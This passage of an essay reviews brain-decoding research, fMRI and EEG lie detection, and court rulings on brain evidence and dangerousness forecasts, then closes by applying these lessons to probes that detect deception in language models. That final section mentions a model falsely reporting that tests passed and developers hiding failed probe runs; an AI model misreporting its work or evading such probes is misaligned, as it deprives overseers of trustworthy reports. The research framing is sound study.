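Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007), in *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, scanned eight volunteers who secretly chose whether to add or subtract two numbers. They chose when cued by the word "select", then held the choice in mind for 2.7 to 10.8 seconds until the numbers appeared. Two seconds later they saw four possible answers, including the correct sum and the correct difference, and pressed a button to pick one, which showed whether they had added or subtracted. The answers appeared in random positions, so volunteers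 could not prepare a particular finger movement during the delay, and the brain activity recorded then cannot simply reflect such preparation.

Each volunteer did eight runs of 32 trials. For each run, the researchers combined the delay periods into one pattern for adding and one for subtracting. They trained a classifier on the patterns in a small sphere of voxels from seven runs and tested it on the eighth. They repeated this with the sphere at different positions in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, to map where the classifier could tell the two choices apart. The highest accuracy was 71%, in a region near the midline. Overall activity there was no higher for one choice than for the other.

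The 71% accuracy is for test patterns that each combined about 16 trials, which removes much of the noise, so accuracy for a single trial would probably be lower. Each volunteer supplied only 16 test patterns, and a person guessing would get 11 or more of them right about one time in ten, so the evidence that the region carries information comes from the consistency across eight people. The 71% is also the highest figure on a map of many positions, so it is probably inflated, like the best result of Steele and colleagues.

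In Live Science's *Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*, Haynes cautioned that the method could not lead to a general mind-reading device, because researchers must first observe people thinking each kind of thought they want to recognise. Other teams have extended the method to other options set in advance. *Motor Intentions Decoded from fMRI Signals* describes decoding which type of movement people were about to imagine, with controls for eye movements and hand muscle activity.

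### A choice decoded before the volunteer reports it

*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) describes an attempt to decode a choice before the person was aware of making it. Volunteers watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they pressed a button with either the left or the right index finger, then picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They reported making 88.6% of their decisions within the second before the press.

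Patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, carried information about which button people would choose seven seconds before the decision. Because the blood response lags behind neural activity, Soon and colleagues estimate that the activity came up to ten seconds before the decision. A region in the parietal cortex, further back, was also predictive. The timing of the press could be decoded about five seconds ahead, mostly from different areas, which are involved in preparing movement.

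The accuracy in the frontopolar cortex was about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Bode, He and colleagues (2011), in *Tracking the Unconscious Generation of Free Decisions Using Ultra-High Field fMRI*, repeated the task with a more powerful scanner and reached 57%. Soon and colleagues conclude that a network of brain areas begins to shape a decision long before the person is aware of it. But the early activity could also predict choices with 60% accuracy if it reflected a slight leaning to one side that the person often overrode.

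The brain activity may also have reflected the previous press. People are bad at choosing at random, and someone who tends to alternate will often press left after pressing right. Lages and Jaworska (2012), in *How Predictable are "Spontaneous Decisions" and "Hidden Intentions"?*, ran the same task without a scanner and trained a classifier to predict each press from the one before. The classifier was right 61.6% of the time for the 12 participants who used both buttons about equally often, as the original study required. In a replication of the adding and subtracting task, predictions from the previous choice alone were right 64.1% of the time.

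Soon and colleagues had taken precautions against this. They tested 36 volunteers, used the data of 12 whose choices were balanced, and then analysed equal numbers of left and right presses. Lages and Jaworska argue that these steps are not enough. If a man presses right 20 times and left 12 times, and the researchers keep 12 presses of each kind, the presses just before those are still mostly right presses, so a classifier that picks up leftover activity from the previous press can gain an advantage.

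Lages and Jaworska do not claim that their result refutes the brain studies. If the classifier were picking up activity left over from the previous press, its accuracy should be highest just after that press and then fade. In the frontopolar cortex, accuracy instead rose in the seconds before the decision and fell afterwards. Haynes (2014) similarly said in a lecture that the predictive information grows with distance from the previous trial. This is a fair reply, but Lages and Jaworska note that intervals between presses vary and are often short, so some overlap remains possible.

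Recordings of electrical brain activity do not reveal choices as early as fMRI appears to. Jeay Bizot (2023) compared choices that an instruction dictated, choices that participants made in advance, and spontaneous choices. Preparatory activity began a second or more before spontaneous presses, but a classifier could not predict what people would choose until very close to the movement. Electrical recordings may miss fine patterns that fMRI detects, so both results can be right. But the claim that choices can be read many seconds ahead rests on small gains in accuracy in small groups.

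### Knowing and reckless smugglers

In *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain*, Vilares, Wesley and colleagues (2017) tried to decode two mental states that criminal law treats differently. Under the Model Penal Code, which many American jurisdictions follow, a courier who is sure that there are drugs in her suitcase acts knowingly. If she is unsure but aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk, she acts recklessly and usually faces a lighter punishment. Earlier research had found that ordinary people confuse the two states about 45% of the time when they judge written cases.

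The researchers scanned 40 people from one part of Virginia while they played a smuggling game. On each trial, the player saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which held valuable contents, and decided whether to carry a randomly chosen one through a checkpoint. The player knew he would be carrying the contents if there was only one suitcase, and had a 20% chance of carrying them if there were five. Another display showed the chance of a search, between 0 and 80%. Half the players saw this display before the suitcases, and the other half saw it after.

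For players who saw the chance of a search first, a classifier separated one-suitcase trials from five-suitcase trials out of sample with an AUC of 0.789 and 71% accuracy. Only about one in 200 classifiers trained on shuffled labels did as well. The method failed for players who saw the suitcases first, with an AUC of 0.287 and 32% accuracy, which is worse than guessing. The researchers suggest that these players may have waited to see the chance of a search before they weighed the risk. Repeatedly splitting a small data set with little usable signal can also produce scores well below chance.

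Accuracy also depended on how far the reckless state was from certainty.

| Comparison (search chance shown first) | Risk in the reckless case | AUC | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suitcase or five | 20% | 0.789 | 71% |
| One suitcase or four | 25% | 0.82 | 75.7% |
| One suitcase or three | 33% | 0.924 | 79.6% |
| One suitcase or two | 50% | 0.678 | 55.3% |

Accuracy on the last comparison was not significantly better than chance. That comparison is the closest to the cases juries find hard, in which the defendant strongly suspected the truth.

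The classifier may simply have detected how many suitcases were on the screen, since five suitcases look different from one. Visual areas at the back of the brain did help to identify the reckless trials. Vilares and colleagues answer that the other half of the players saw identical pictures and the classifier failed for them, so the pictures alone cannot explain the result. They also found that areas linked to uncertainty and moral judgement helped to identify the knowing trials, but they warn that the same pattern could appear in situations unrelated to crime.

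Vilares and colleagues stress two limits on legal use. They scanned participants during the act, but a defendant would be scanned hours or years later, and nobody knows whether such a scan could recover the person's mental state at the time. The classifier also needed correct labels to train on, and these came from the ordinary reasoning that a player who accepts the only suitcase knows what is in it. They conclude that it "would be absurd" to reduce assessing a defendant's mental state to classifying brain data. They think the work could instead help show that the law's categories correspond to real psychological differences.

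### Detecting lies with fMRI

Research on lie detection is based on the idea that lying takes extra mental work, because the liar must hold back the truth and say something else. Daniel Langleben's group at the University of Pennsylvania gave volunteers playing cards and told them to deny having a particular card when a computer asked about it. In *Telling Truth From Lie in Individual Subjects With Fast Event-Related fMRI* (2005), Langleben, Loughead and colleagues distinguished individual lies from truthful answers with 78% accuracy and an AUC of 0.85.

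*Detecting Deception Using Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Kozel, Johnson and colleagues, 2005) used a mock theft. Each volunteer took either a ring or a watch and then denied taking each one while in the scanner, so one denial was true and the other false. The researchers developed their method on 30 people and then applied it to 31 others, correctly identifying the stolen object for 93% of the first group and 90% of the second. Testing a finished method on new people is a better design than most of the studies of reoffending used.

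But every volunteer in that experiment was lying about one of two objects, and the researchers only had to say which. An investigator usually wants to know whether a person is lying at all. A 2009 study by Kozel and colleagues came closer to testing this. Some volunteers carried out a mock sabotage and others did not. The method identified all the saboteurs but cleared only about a third of the innocent volunteers. If 10 of 100 suspects were guilty, a test with those error rates would flag all 10 and about 60 innocent people, so only about one in seven of the people flagged would be guilty.

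The brain activity in these tasks is not specific to lying either. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* links deliberate lies to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, an area on the upper outer side of the front of the brain, and false memories to the right anterior hippocampus. It cautions that something unrelated to the answer may activate the same regions during questioning. Volunteers told to lie about an item must also remember it and treat it as special, so a study that compares that item with ordinary ones may detect memory or attention. The review finds no proven method for assessing the truth of testimony, although companies have sold lie-detection scans and lawyers have offered them to American courts.

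Ganis, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2011), in *Lying in the Scanner*, showed that people can easily defeat the method. Volunteers concealed a personally significant date shown among other dates, and the researchers detected the concealment in every case. They then taught the volunteers to move a finger or toe imperceptibly whenever certain irrelevant dates appeared. This gave those dates a meaning of their own, and accuracy fell to 33%.

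### Detecting guilty knowledge with EEG

Another kind of test tries to detect recognition rather than lying. Suppose the police know that a burglar took a green vase and have kept this secret. They show a suspect the words "green vase" among the names of several equally plausible objects. The burglar should find the vase meaningful, while an innocent person should react to all the items alike. EEG can record this difference because a rare and meaningful item usually produces a positive wave, called the P300, about 300 milliseconds or more after it appears.

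Farwell and Donchin (1991), in *The Truth Will Out*, had 20 volunteers act out a spying scenario, then tested each of them twice, once on details of that scenario and once on details of one they did not know. Volunteers pressed one button for target words they had memorised and another for irrelevant words and the scenario details. The targets showed the researchers what recognition looked like in that person. If the brain response to the scenario details resembled the response to the targets, the researchers concluded that the person knew those details. They classified 35 of the 40 tests correctly and called the other five indeterminate.

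Recognition is narrower than intent, so it is easier to define and test, and testing for it does not depend on what the person says. *Forensic Brain-Reading and Mental Privacy in European Human Rights Law* notes that some reactions measurable by neuroimaging are automatic and outside a person's control, so such tests might work even when someone is trying to deceive. But people can sometimes defeat them. In *Simple, Effective Countermeasures to P300-Based Tests of Detection of Concealed Information* (2004), Rosenfeld, Soskins and colleagues taught volunteers to perform secret acts, such as wiggling a toe, when irrelevant items appeared. In one experiment the detection rate fell from 82% to 18%. Researchers have since designed versions that are harder to defeat.

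A positive result shows at most that a person recognises a detail. A witness would recognise the green vase, as would someone who had read about it in a newspaper or heard about it from an earlier interrogator, but a burglar who took it in the dark might not. The volunteers in the spying experiment had the best conditions for remembering the details, because they had learned them well and took the test soon afterwards.

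### Decoding inner speech

Recent decoders can recover much more than a choice between two buttons. In *Inner Speech in Motor Cortex and Implications for Speech Neuroprostheses*, Kunz and colleagues (2025) aimed to restore communication for people with severe paralysis. Their four participants had tiny electrodes implanted in the part of the brain that controls movement. Participants imagined saying sentences, and software turned the signals into words from a vocabulary of 125,000, with up to 74% accuracy. Implanted electrodes avoid the delay and blurring of fMRI because they record from close to individual neurons, but they require surgery.

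In the same experiments, the researchers could sometimes pick up inner speech that they had not asked for, such as numbers while participants counted shapes on a screen. To protect privacy, they tested keeping the decoder off until the participant imagined a particular password, which the software recognised more than 98% of the time.

Decoding without surgery still needs long preparation with a willing person. For *Semantic Reconstruction of Continuous Language From Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2023), Tang, LeBel and colleagues recorded about 16 hours of fMRI from each participant listening to stories. Their software then produced text that captured the gist of new stories, and sometimes of stories the participant only imagined. A decoder trained on other people's brains did little better than chance, and participants could disrupt their own decoder with silent tasks such as counting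 or naming animals. These results are consistent with the 2020 judgment of Tortora and colleagues that a general mind-reading technique was unlikely in the very near future.

### From a laboratory choice to a crime

An investigator who wants to know what a suspect intended months earlier lacks the data needed to train these decoders. Haynes and colleagues could train on dozens of intentions to add and dozens to subtract from the same person, but no one can record a suspect forming dozens of intentions to kill and dozens of intentions only to frighten. The investigator would also have to label each recording correctly, and the suspect's intention is what the court has to decide.

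The investigator could train the classifier on other intentions or other people and hope that the patterns carry over. *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions* tested whether patterns carry over between contexts. A classifier trained and tested in the same context could decode people's intended actions, and decoding still worked when people had different reasons for choosing the same action. Decoding failed when the classifier was trained in one context and tested in another. The statistical evidence against a shared pattern was only weak to moderate, but a change of context within one experiment is much smaller than the difference between a laboratory game and a bar fight. *The role of fMRI in the mind decoding process in adults*, a systematic review of work from 2000 to 2024, also warns that results may depend on the task and may not hold in real situations.

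A scan taken after the event can only record what the person now remembers, imagines or believes about their intention, because the intention itself is gone. A defendant who has spent a year rehearsing the claim that the gun went off by accident may recall it that way. Vilares and colleagues suggest testing whether pictures of the scene could recreate the original mental state, but even if this seemed to work, the scan might reflect the rehearsed version.

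Decoding intentions is of little help in forecasting an offence, because the intention does not yet exist. Soon and colleagues predicted a choice seconds ahead, in people who had already agreed to press one of two buttons. A prisoner due for release has usually formed no plan for an assault two years later. He may have a disposition, such as a weak tendency to stop before acting, which the go/no-go task in New Mexico was designed to measure. Better decoding of present intentions would not by itself improve a forecast of what he will do.

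## Court cases and legal objections

Courts have mostly considered brain measurements as evidence that someone lied or knew about a crime. American judges have excluded lie-detection scans from trials, and India's Supreme Court has barred investigators from testing suspects' brains without their consent. Courts have more readily accepted expert predictions of future violence, even with little proof that the predictions were accurate. A brain-based forecast of reoffending would raise the legal issues of both kinds of evidence.

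### An fMRI lie test in a fraud trial

Lorne Semrau, a psychologist, owned two companies that sent psychiatrists to nursing homes in Tennessee and Mississippi. Prosecutors accused him of billing public insurance for a more expensive type of visit than the psychiatrists had recorded. He said that the billing codes were confusing and that he had acted in good faith, so the case depended largely on his intent. His lawyer approached Steven Laken, who ran Cephos, a company that sold lie detection by fMRI. Laken agreed to test Semrau and testify for free.

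Judge Jane Stranch's opinion for a federal appeals court in *United States v. Lorne Semrau* (2012) describes how Laken tested Semrau. Semrau lay in the scanner while a screen showed him questions, such as whether he had used a certain code to defraud Medicare, and told him whether to answer each one truthfully or lie. Laken ran one scan about the billing codes and another about charges for a test of involuntary movements. The first result was "not deceptive" and the second was "deceptive". Semrau had complained of tiredness, so Laken shortened the questions on the second topic and scanned him again two weeks later. The new result was "not deceptive".

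The trial judge kept all of this from the jury, which convicted Semrau on three counts of fraud and acquitted him on the other counts it decided. The appeals court upheld the exclusion on two separate grounds. One was Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which requires an expert to use reliable methods and apply them reliably. Judges applying the rule usually ask whether the method has been tested and peer-reviewed, how often it errs, and whether the field accepts it.

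Laken's method did reasonably well on testing and review. He cited accuracy of 86% to 97% in laboratory studies, though he conceded that it was only 71% in the mock-sabotage study. But nobody knew the error rate for real accusations, where a person may have repeated a lie for years and faces prison if not believed. Stranch doubted that researchers could measure it. Researchers can score a lie detector only if they know who is lying, and only Semrau knew whether his denials were true. Semrau was also 63, older than the volunteers in Laken's studies, who were between 18 and 50.

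The third scan troubled the judges most. Laken dismissed its "deceptive" result because, in one study, the method had recognised truthful people as truthful only 6% of the time. His report concluded from this that a "deceptive" result is right only 6% of the time, which Peter Imrey, a statistician, told the court was incorrect. If 100 liars and 100 truthful people took the test, and it flagged every liar and 94 of the truthful, then 100 of the 194 people flagged, or 52%, would be liars. That share would be much lower if few of those tested were lying, so the 6% figure alone cannot show how often a "deceptive" result is right.

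A method that flags nearly everyone also gives the examiner an excuse to repeat the test until the person passes. Laken described a pass as completely accurate for a truthful person. But even if a liar had only a 5% chance of passing each scan, he would have about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten scans.

The other ground was Rule 403, which lets a judge exclude evidence that is more likely to mislead a jury than to help it. The prosecution did not know about the test and could not suggest questions, and Semrau could have withheld a bad result. Laken also admitted that his conclusion covered the answers as a whole, so Semrau might have lied on some of the most important questions. The jury had to decide dozens of separate charges, and Semrau could have been truthful overall and still guilty of three of them.

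An appeals court reviewing this kind of decision considers only whether the trial judge acted reasonably and may not consider research published since, so the ruling is not a permanent ban. The judges accept that a better technology might one day pass Rule 403, in a passage quoted in Day on Torts' *Use of Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*. A month earlier, Maryland judge Eric Johnson had excluded an fMRI lie test from a murder trial. According to the MacArthur Foundation Research Network on Law and Neuroscience's *fMRI and Lie Detection*, he applied the older *Frye* standard, which requires that scientists in the field generally accept a method, and found that they did not.

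### Brain tests in India

In June 2008 an Indian trial court convicted Aditi Sharma of killing her former fiancé with arsenic after she had left him for another man. Wooster's summary of the case, *State of Maharashtra v. Sharma*, records that she agreed to a brain electrical oscillation signature test, for which technicians attached 32 electrodes to her head. An investigator reads out statements about the crime while the suspect sits silently, and software looks for signs of "experiential knowledge", which are supposed to mean that the suspect remembers taking part. This is a much stronger claim than the guilty-knowledge tests described earlier can support, since they show at best that a person recognises a detail.

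The court relied heavily on the result and sentenced Sharma and her husband to life in prison. MPR News' *The end of lying as we know it* (2008) cited a New York Times report that no country had previously convicted anyone on such evidence. One American scientist called it "unconscionable" and another "fascinating". According to the website findingDulcinea, an Indian expert committee found that the scientific basis for using such tests in court was "sub-optimal".

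The Bombay High Court released the couple on bail within a year. Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009) explains that the court found no real evidence of a conspiracy in the husband's case. Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010) notes that the decision to release Sharma did not mention the brain test. The judges found the rest of the case too weak, so they gave no guidance on whether the test was reliable.

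In May 2010, Chief Justice K.G. Balakrishnan of India's Supreme Court ruled in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. Versus State of Karnataka* on three techniques that police had used on people without their consent. These were the polygraph, narcoanalysis (in which a drug lowers a person's inhibitions), and the Brain Electrical Activation Profile (a recognition test based on the P300 wave). The government argued that the tests caused no bodily harm, would be used only to generate leads, and might replace the beatings that some police officers used in interrogation.

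Balakrishnan called that last argument circular, because it offered one form of improper behaviour in place of another. He held that forcing anyone to take the tests violates the constitutional right against self-incrimination, and that this right protects suspects and witnesses during an investigation as well as defendants at trial. He also held that forced testing intrudes unjustifiably on mental privacy. He rejected the claim that police would use the tests only for terrible crimes, since police in the cases before him had already used them for many kinds of crime. He added that the tests would not help much in an emergency, because preparing and interpreting them takes time.

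Test results are not evidence by themselves, even when the person agreed to the test, because the person has no conscious control over the responses. If the results lead police to an object such as a hidden weapon, that object can be evidence. The person must see a lawyer and consent before a magistrate, and an independent body such as a hospital must run the test. Balakrishnan also doubted that the inventors of a technique could judge it fairly, and pointed out that no one had done a rigorous, independent study of the P300 test.

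### Forecasts of dangerousness

Thomas Barefoot murdered a police officer in Texas. Before the judge could sentence him to death, the jury had to find a probability that he would commit further violence and remain a threat to society. Nadelhoffer, Bibas and colleagues (2010) report in *Neuroprediction, Violence, and the Law* that the prosecution called two psychiatrists who had never met him. The lawyers described to them a hypothetical man with a bad reputation, four earlier non-violent offences, an escape from jail and the murder of an officer. One psychiatrist was reasonably certain that such a man would be violent again. The other, James Grigson, put the chance at "one hundred percent and absolute".

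In *Barefoot v. Estelle* (1983), the Supreme Court allowed psychiatrists to testify about a defendant's future danger. The American Psychiatric Association had told the justices that psychiatrists' forecasts of long-term violence were wrong about two times in three. Justice Byron White answered that nobody claimed the forecasts were always wrong, only most of the time. He reasoned that if ordinary jurors could judge future danger, it made no sense to bar psychiatrists from giving an opinion. He added that the defence could expose bad forecasts by questioning the experts and calling its own.

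White had a point about the numbers. If 10% of a group will go on to commit violence, an expert who can pick out a subgroup in which a third will do so has some predictive skill. But Grigson gave the jury a figure of 100%, and he had no records of past forecasts against which anyone could check it. California's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion two years earlier in *People v. Murtishaw*, ruling that such forecasts were too unreliable and prejudicial for a death penalty hearing.

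The contrast with Semrau's case is due in large part to the stage of the proceedings. The Federal Rules of Evidence do not govern sentencing hearings or bind parole boards. A brain-based forecast would be most useful at sentencing and parole, where the checks that kept Laken's testimony from a jury are weakest. Nadelhoffer and colleagues take no position on whether courts should use forecasts, but argue that if they do, everyone should want the forecasts to be as accurate as possible, provided that better methods create no new moral or legal problems.

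### Limits set by statute

Since 2011, Article 16-14 of the French Civil Code has allowed brain imaging only for medical care, scientific research and expert reports to courts. In 2021, parliament removed functional imaging from the expert reports. The person must consent in writing after learning the nature and purpose of the scan, and can withdraw at any time. An expert can therefore still show a French court a scan of a tumour, but not the cingulate activity measured in New Mexico. The 2021 exclusion would apparently not cover the brain-age method of Kiehl and colleagues, which uses structural scans, although a forecast based on brain age is no less speculative than one based on activity.

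Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics to predict whether they will commit a crime. Profiling means any automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, including predicting their behaviour. The ban would very probably cover a program that predicted a prisoner's risk of reoffending from a brain scan alone. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective facts. This exception concerns past crimes, so it would not obviously cover a forecast for a parole board.

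A score that combines a scan with a criminal record is harder to classify. If a tool that assesses the risk of reoffending does not rely solely on profiling, the Act classes it as high-risk, so it is legal under strict conditions. The Malmö model, which combined blood flow with age at first crime and other ordinary factors, might fall into this category if a clinician made the final judgement. A checklist that a clinician adds up by hand is not an AI system. So a developer could move a brain-based score from banned to regulated by adding a few facts from the person's file, without making the scan more informative.

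UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It asks governments to protect mental privacy, treat neural data as sensitive, and require free and informed consent. The recommendation is not legally binding, so a parole board could not breach it as it could breach French law.

### Claiming too much for brain evidence

Stephen Morse, an American law professor, coined the mocking diagnosis "brain overclaim syndrome" in the mid-2000s for people who draw conclusions about criminal responsibility that neuroscience cannot support. Legal responsibility depends on whether a person understood what he was doing and could respond to reasons, which a scan does not show. Morse argues that all behaviour has causes in the brain, so finding one of them cannot by itself excuse anybody.

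Lawyers on both sides could exaggerate what the same scan shows. A lawyer defending the 24-year-old from the earlier example could say that his weak response to errors made it hard for him to stop, and a prosecutor could say that it makes him likely to offend again. Haveman and colleagues note that activity in the anterior cingulate also changes in depression, anxiety and addiction. Tortora and colleagues worry that neuroscience has a "seductive allure" that leads judges and juries to overrate it.

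Morse's argument is strongest against claims about responsibility. A forecast doesn't require a theory of blame or of causes. Parole boards use age to predict reoffending without knowing exactly why it works, and a scan that reliably improved forecasts for new people would be useful in the same way. Brain images may also sway jurors less than people feared. *Neuroimages as Evidence in a Mens Rea Defense* (Schweitzer, Saks and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which brain images had no influence on mock jurors beyond that of the same neuroscience explained in words.

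Even careful researchers can exaggerate accuracy. Haveman and colleagues write that neurobiological measures can improve predictions of reoffending by 5–20%, citing the Malmö and Rotterdam studies among others. But the Malmö study was very small, and the gain in Rotterdam did not come from brain scanning. Several of the 16 people in Haveman and colleagues' focus groups were more sceptical. Their guesses ranged from a marginal gain to 10–15%, and one academic remarked that impulsivity and stress tolerance can be assessed from behaviour without such sophisticated measurement.

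### From a group to one defendant

Expert testimony often applies findings about groups to one person, a difficulty that David Faigman, John Monahan and Christopher Slobogin named "group to individual" (G2i) inference. In their 2014 article, they separate "framework" evidence, which is about people in general, from "diagnostic" evidence, which is about the person in court, and ask judges to test each. The finding that 60% of the New Mexico men with low cingulate activity were rearrested is framework evidence. An expert who says that a particular prisoner has a 60% chance of rearrest is giving diagnostic evidence and needs to show that the figure holds for someone like him.

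Haveman and colleagues also object on moral grounds that judging people by their group conflicts with their dignity as unique individuals. One of their participants, uneasy about risk instruments in general, felt that brain-based ones would make assessors see even less of the person behind the offence.

The usual reply is that every forecast about an individual is based on groups. A doctor who tells a patient that an operation works in 80% of cases is using group data, and a parole officer who trusts her experience is comparing the person with others she has known, but less carefully. This reply is correct but incomplete. Refusing to use group data would not produce knowledge about the individual, and Haveman and colleagues accept that current risk tools have the same problem.

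A person belongs to many groups. If 60% of men with low cingulate activity reoffend and 30% of men over 45 do, neither figure gives the risk for a 50-year-old with low activity. To estimate that risk, researchers need data on enough older men with low activity, and a study of 96 prisoners contains very few. Ordinary risk assessment tools have the same problem, but they are based on thousands of cases, while the scan studies are based on dozens or a few hundred. Inferring one person's risk from group data is legitimate in principle, but the available brain data are usually too sparse to support a decision about a man's freedom.

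### Detention for a disposition

Criminal law normally punishes people for what they have done. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to drugs, because addiction is a condition, not an act. Keeping a man locked up because his brain responds weakly to errors looks like the same mistake, since a weak response isn't an act either.

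Nadelhoffer and colleagues reply in effect that the law already uses prediction widely, from bail to parole. A state can also confine people with a mental disorder who pose a danger to themselves or others, without a crime or a fixed end date. But in *Foucha v. Louisiana* (1992), the Supreme Court refused to let a state hold a man who was no longer mentally ill merely because he seemed dangerous. Parole is easier to defend because the prisoner was sentenced for an act, and the forecast affects only how much of the sentence he serves in prison.

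Like a brain scan, age measures something other than conduct. It is a strong predictor, and nobody chooses it. But most of what a parole board weighs, such as convictions, drug use or work, either happened through the person's own choices or can change through them. Participants in the focus groups wanted brain findings linked to some possibility of change. One of them, an academic, said that without it the patient is on a "hopeless path". Tortora and colleagues similarly argue for treating brain measures as targets for rehabilitation, which could let some people go home earlier. At present there is little to offer them, because follow-up studies have not yet shown that changing the measured brain activity reduces reoffending.

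### Stigma

Tortora and colleagues warn that sorting people by their scans could become "modern phrenology", a reference to the nineteenth-century practice of reading character from the shape of the skull. A label might follow someone to an employer or an insurer, and it might also change the person. They cite work by Stanford researchers who told people they carried a gene for obesity or poor exercise capacity, and found that the news altered how their bodies responded to a meal or to exercise. An academic in the focus groups imagined an offender concluding that his brain does these things and he cannot help it.

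Existing instruments, such as the psychopathy checklist, also stigmatise people who score high. Haveman and colleagues argue that the risk of stigma generally falls as assessments get more accurate, because fewer harmless people are labelled dangerous. Tortora and colleagues think brain data might even reduce bias, because scans, unlike police files, do not contain officers' prejudices.

A program that predicts offending from brain scans learns from arrest records which scans to label "high risk". If police arrest some groups more readily than others for the same behaviour, the program will learn to treat brain features common in those groups as signs of high risk.

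### Mental privacy and integrity

European lawyers discuss brain scans mainly under the European Convention on Human Rights. Haveman and colleagues distinguish neural data from the mental data inferred from them to show which Convention rights apply. Neural data are sensitive in the way DNA is, so taking them without consent can breach the right to private life (Article 8). For mental data, freedom of thought (Article 9) and freedom of expression (Article 10) also apply.

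The distinction between neural and mental data is real, but it is hard to apply in advance, because a new program could later extract mental data from a recording that is only neural data today. Focus group participants feared that a harmless scan might reveal far more in ten years, and clinicians doubted that their institutions could protect the files. A rule that restricts only the interpretation of recordings would come too late for data that many offices already hold.

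One academic in the groups asked why anyone should feel differently about brains. Police take blood from drivers and fingerprints from suspects, and a Dutch psychiatric report for a court covers a person's whole life. Article 8 allows intrusions that are necessary to prevent crime. A scan that made forecasts much better might meet that test, but the small and unreliable gains measured so far would not be a good reason for any compulsory scan.

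Objections based on integrity concern changing a person's mind rather than looking into it. Researchers have passed weak electrical currents through offenders' scalps to reduce aggression, and a forecast that identified a brain region could lead to treatment of that region. Haveman and colleagues find that European law has clearer grounds for overriding physical integrity than mental integrity. Supporters of such treatment compare it with compulsory medication, which courts already permit and which also alters the brain.

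### Self-incrimination

People accused of crimes may refuse to give evidence against themselves, but police can still take their blood, because blood is a physical object and not a statement. An Indian lower court had treated brain tests like blood tests, since the suspect says nothing. Balakrishnan disagreed, reasoning that a recognition test matters only because it conveys what the person knows, so forcing it on someone is like forcing an answer. The US Supreme Court had hinted at a similar view in *Schmerber v. California* (1966), when it allowed a compulsory blood test but remarked that some physical tests, such as lie detectors, may be aimed at drawing out testimony.

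Whether the right to silence covers a forecast of reoffending depends largely on the kind of scan. An image of grey matter doesn't show what a person remembers or believes, so the comparison with blood is fair. The go/no-go task is an intermediate case, because the scanner records how the person responds to a test but not any knowledge of a crime. The Supreme Court considered a similar forecast, made without a scanner, in *Estelle v. Smith* (1981). Grigson had examined a defendant before trial, supposedly to see whether he was fit to stand trial, and then used what he heard to tell the jury that the man would be dangerous. The Court overturned the death sentence, partly because nobody had warned the defendant that he could stay silent and that his words might be used against him. The right to silence can therefore cover forecasts as well as confessions, at least when the forecast is based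 on a person's own words.

### Consent under pressure

Head movements spoil an fMRI scan, so neuroprediction needs the person's cooperation, and prisoners and patients in secure care have strong reasons to cooperate. A practitioner in the focus groups described telling a patient that he may refuse an assessment but cannot be released until someone has assessed his risk. Haveman and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a "coercive offer".

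The interviewees agreed that nobody should be scanned for risk assessment without at least consenting. One "expert by experience", someone with personal experience of forensic care, estimated that people's fear of a scan being used against them outweighs the hope it brings. One suggestion was for an independent committee to review whether people with intellectual disabilities or psychological conditions had chosen freely. Only two of the 16 participants were experts by experience, and the researchers recruited through their own professional networks, so the interviews include few views from the people with the most to lose.

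The reply is again that existing practice works the same way. Prisoners join therapy programmes partly to impress parole boards, and few people think the programmes should close. A choice between two unpleasant options may still be better than having only one. But the fairness of an offer depends on whether the claims made for it are true. If a man accepts a scan because he believes it can show that he is safe, and it can hardly show that about anyone, he has not been given a fair choice. The same concern applies to Sharma, who also agreed to her test.

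### Which objections apply to an AI model

The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a handbook for American judges, treats rules of evidence separately from constitutional rights when it discusses neuroscience in court. The objections above fall into roughly the same two groups.

Legal objections about consent, self-incrimination, mental privacy and integrity, stigma, and detention for a disposition protect a person who has something to lose, and they have no settled counterpart for a model. No legislature has given a model a right to silence, and a developer doesn't need anyone's permission on the model's behalf to read its activations. A company may also refuse to release a model because of a disposition alone, and most people would call this prudent. Some privacy questions remain for users, because stored activations can carry information about the person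 whose text the model was processing.

The objections about evidence carry over almost unchanged. In the earlier example, a probe suggested that a software model knew its report of passing tests was false. The faults that the judges found in Laken's work are the ones that an assessor of this model should look for:

| Problem in Semrau's case | Equivalent when assessing a model |
|---|---|
| Nobody knew the error rate outside the laboratory | Researchers scored the probe on lies they had told a model to produce |
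| Semrau was older than anyone in the studies | The probe comes from a different model or a different kind of text |
| Laken scanned again after an unwelcome result | A developer tries many probes and reports the one that finds nothing |
| The prosecution could not supervise the test | Outside assessors cannot choose the inputs or see the failed runs |
| The verdict covered all the answers together | One score for a long conversation conceals a single false claim |

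The group-to-individual problem changes more, because replay lets an assessor measure the model's own rate of misconduct instead of the rate among similar models. The doubt is then about the choice of test inputs. Morse's complaint applies in full, since labeling a component of a model "deception" can sound like a finding about the model's intentions before anyone has shown that the label predicts conduct.

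## Experiments that predict behaviour from activations

Researchers look for deception in language models with much the same method used to decode lies from fMRI. An influential early probe separated deceptive from honest replies almost perfectly. Accuracy fell when other teams changed the kind of lie, but a study from October 2026 that used far more training examples has recovered much of the loss. Most of these probes detect a lie as the model produces it. Only a few experiments try to forecast later behaviour, as the follow-up studies of prisoners did.

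### How researchers build and score a probe

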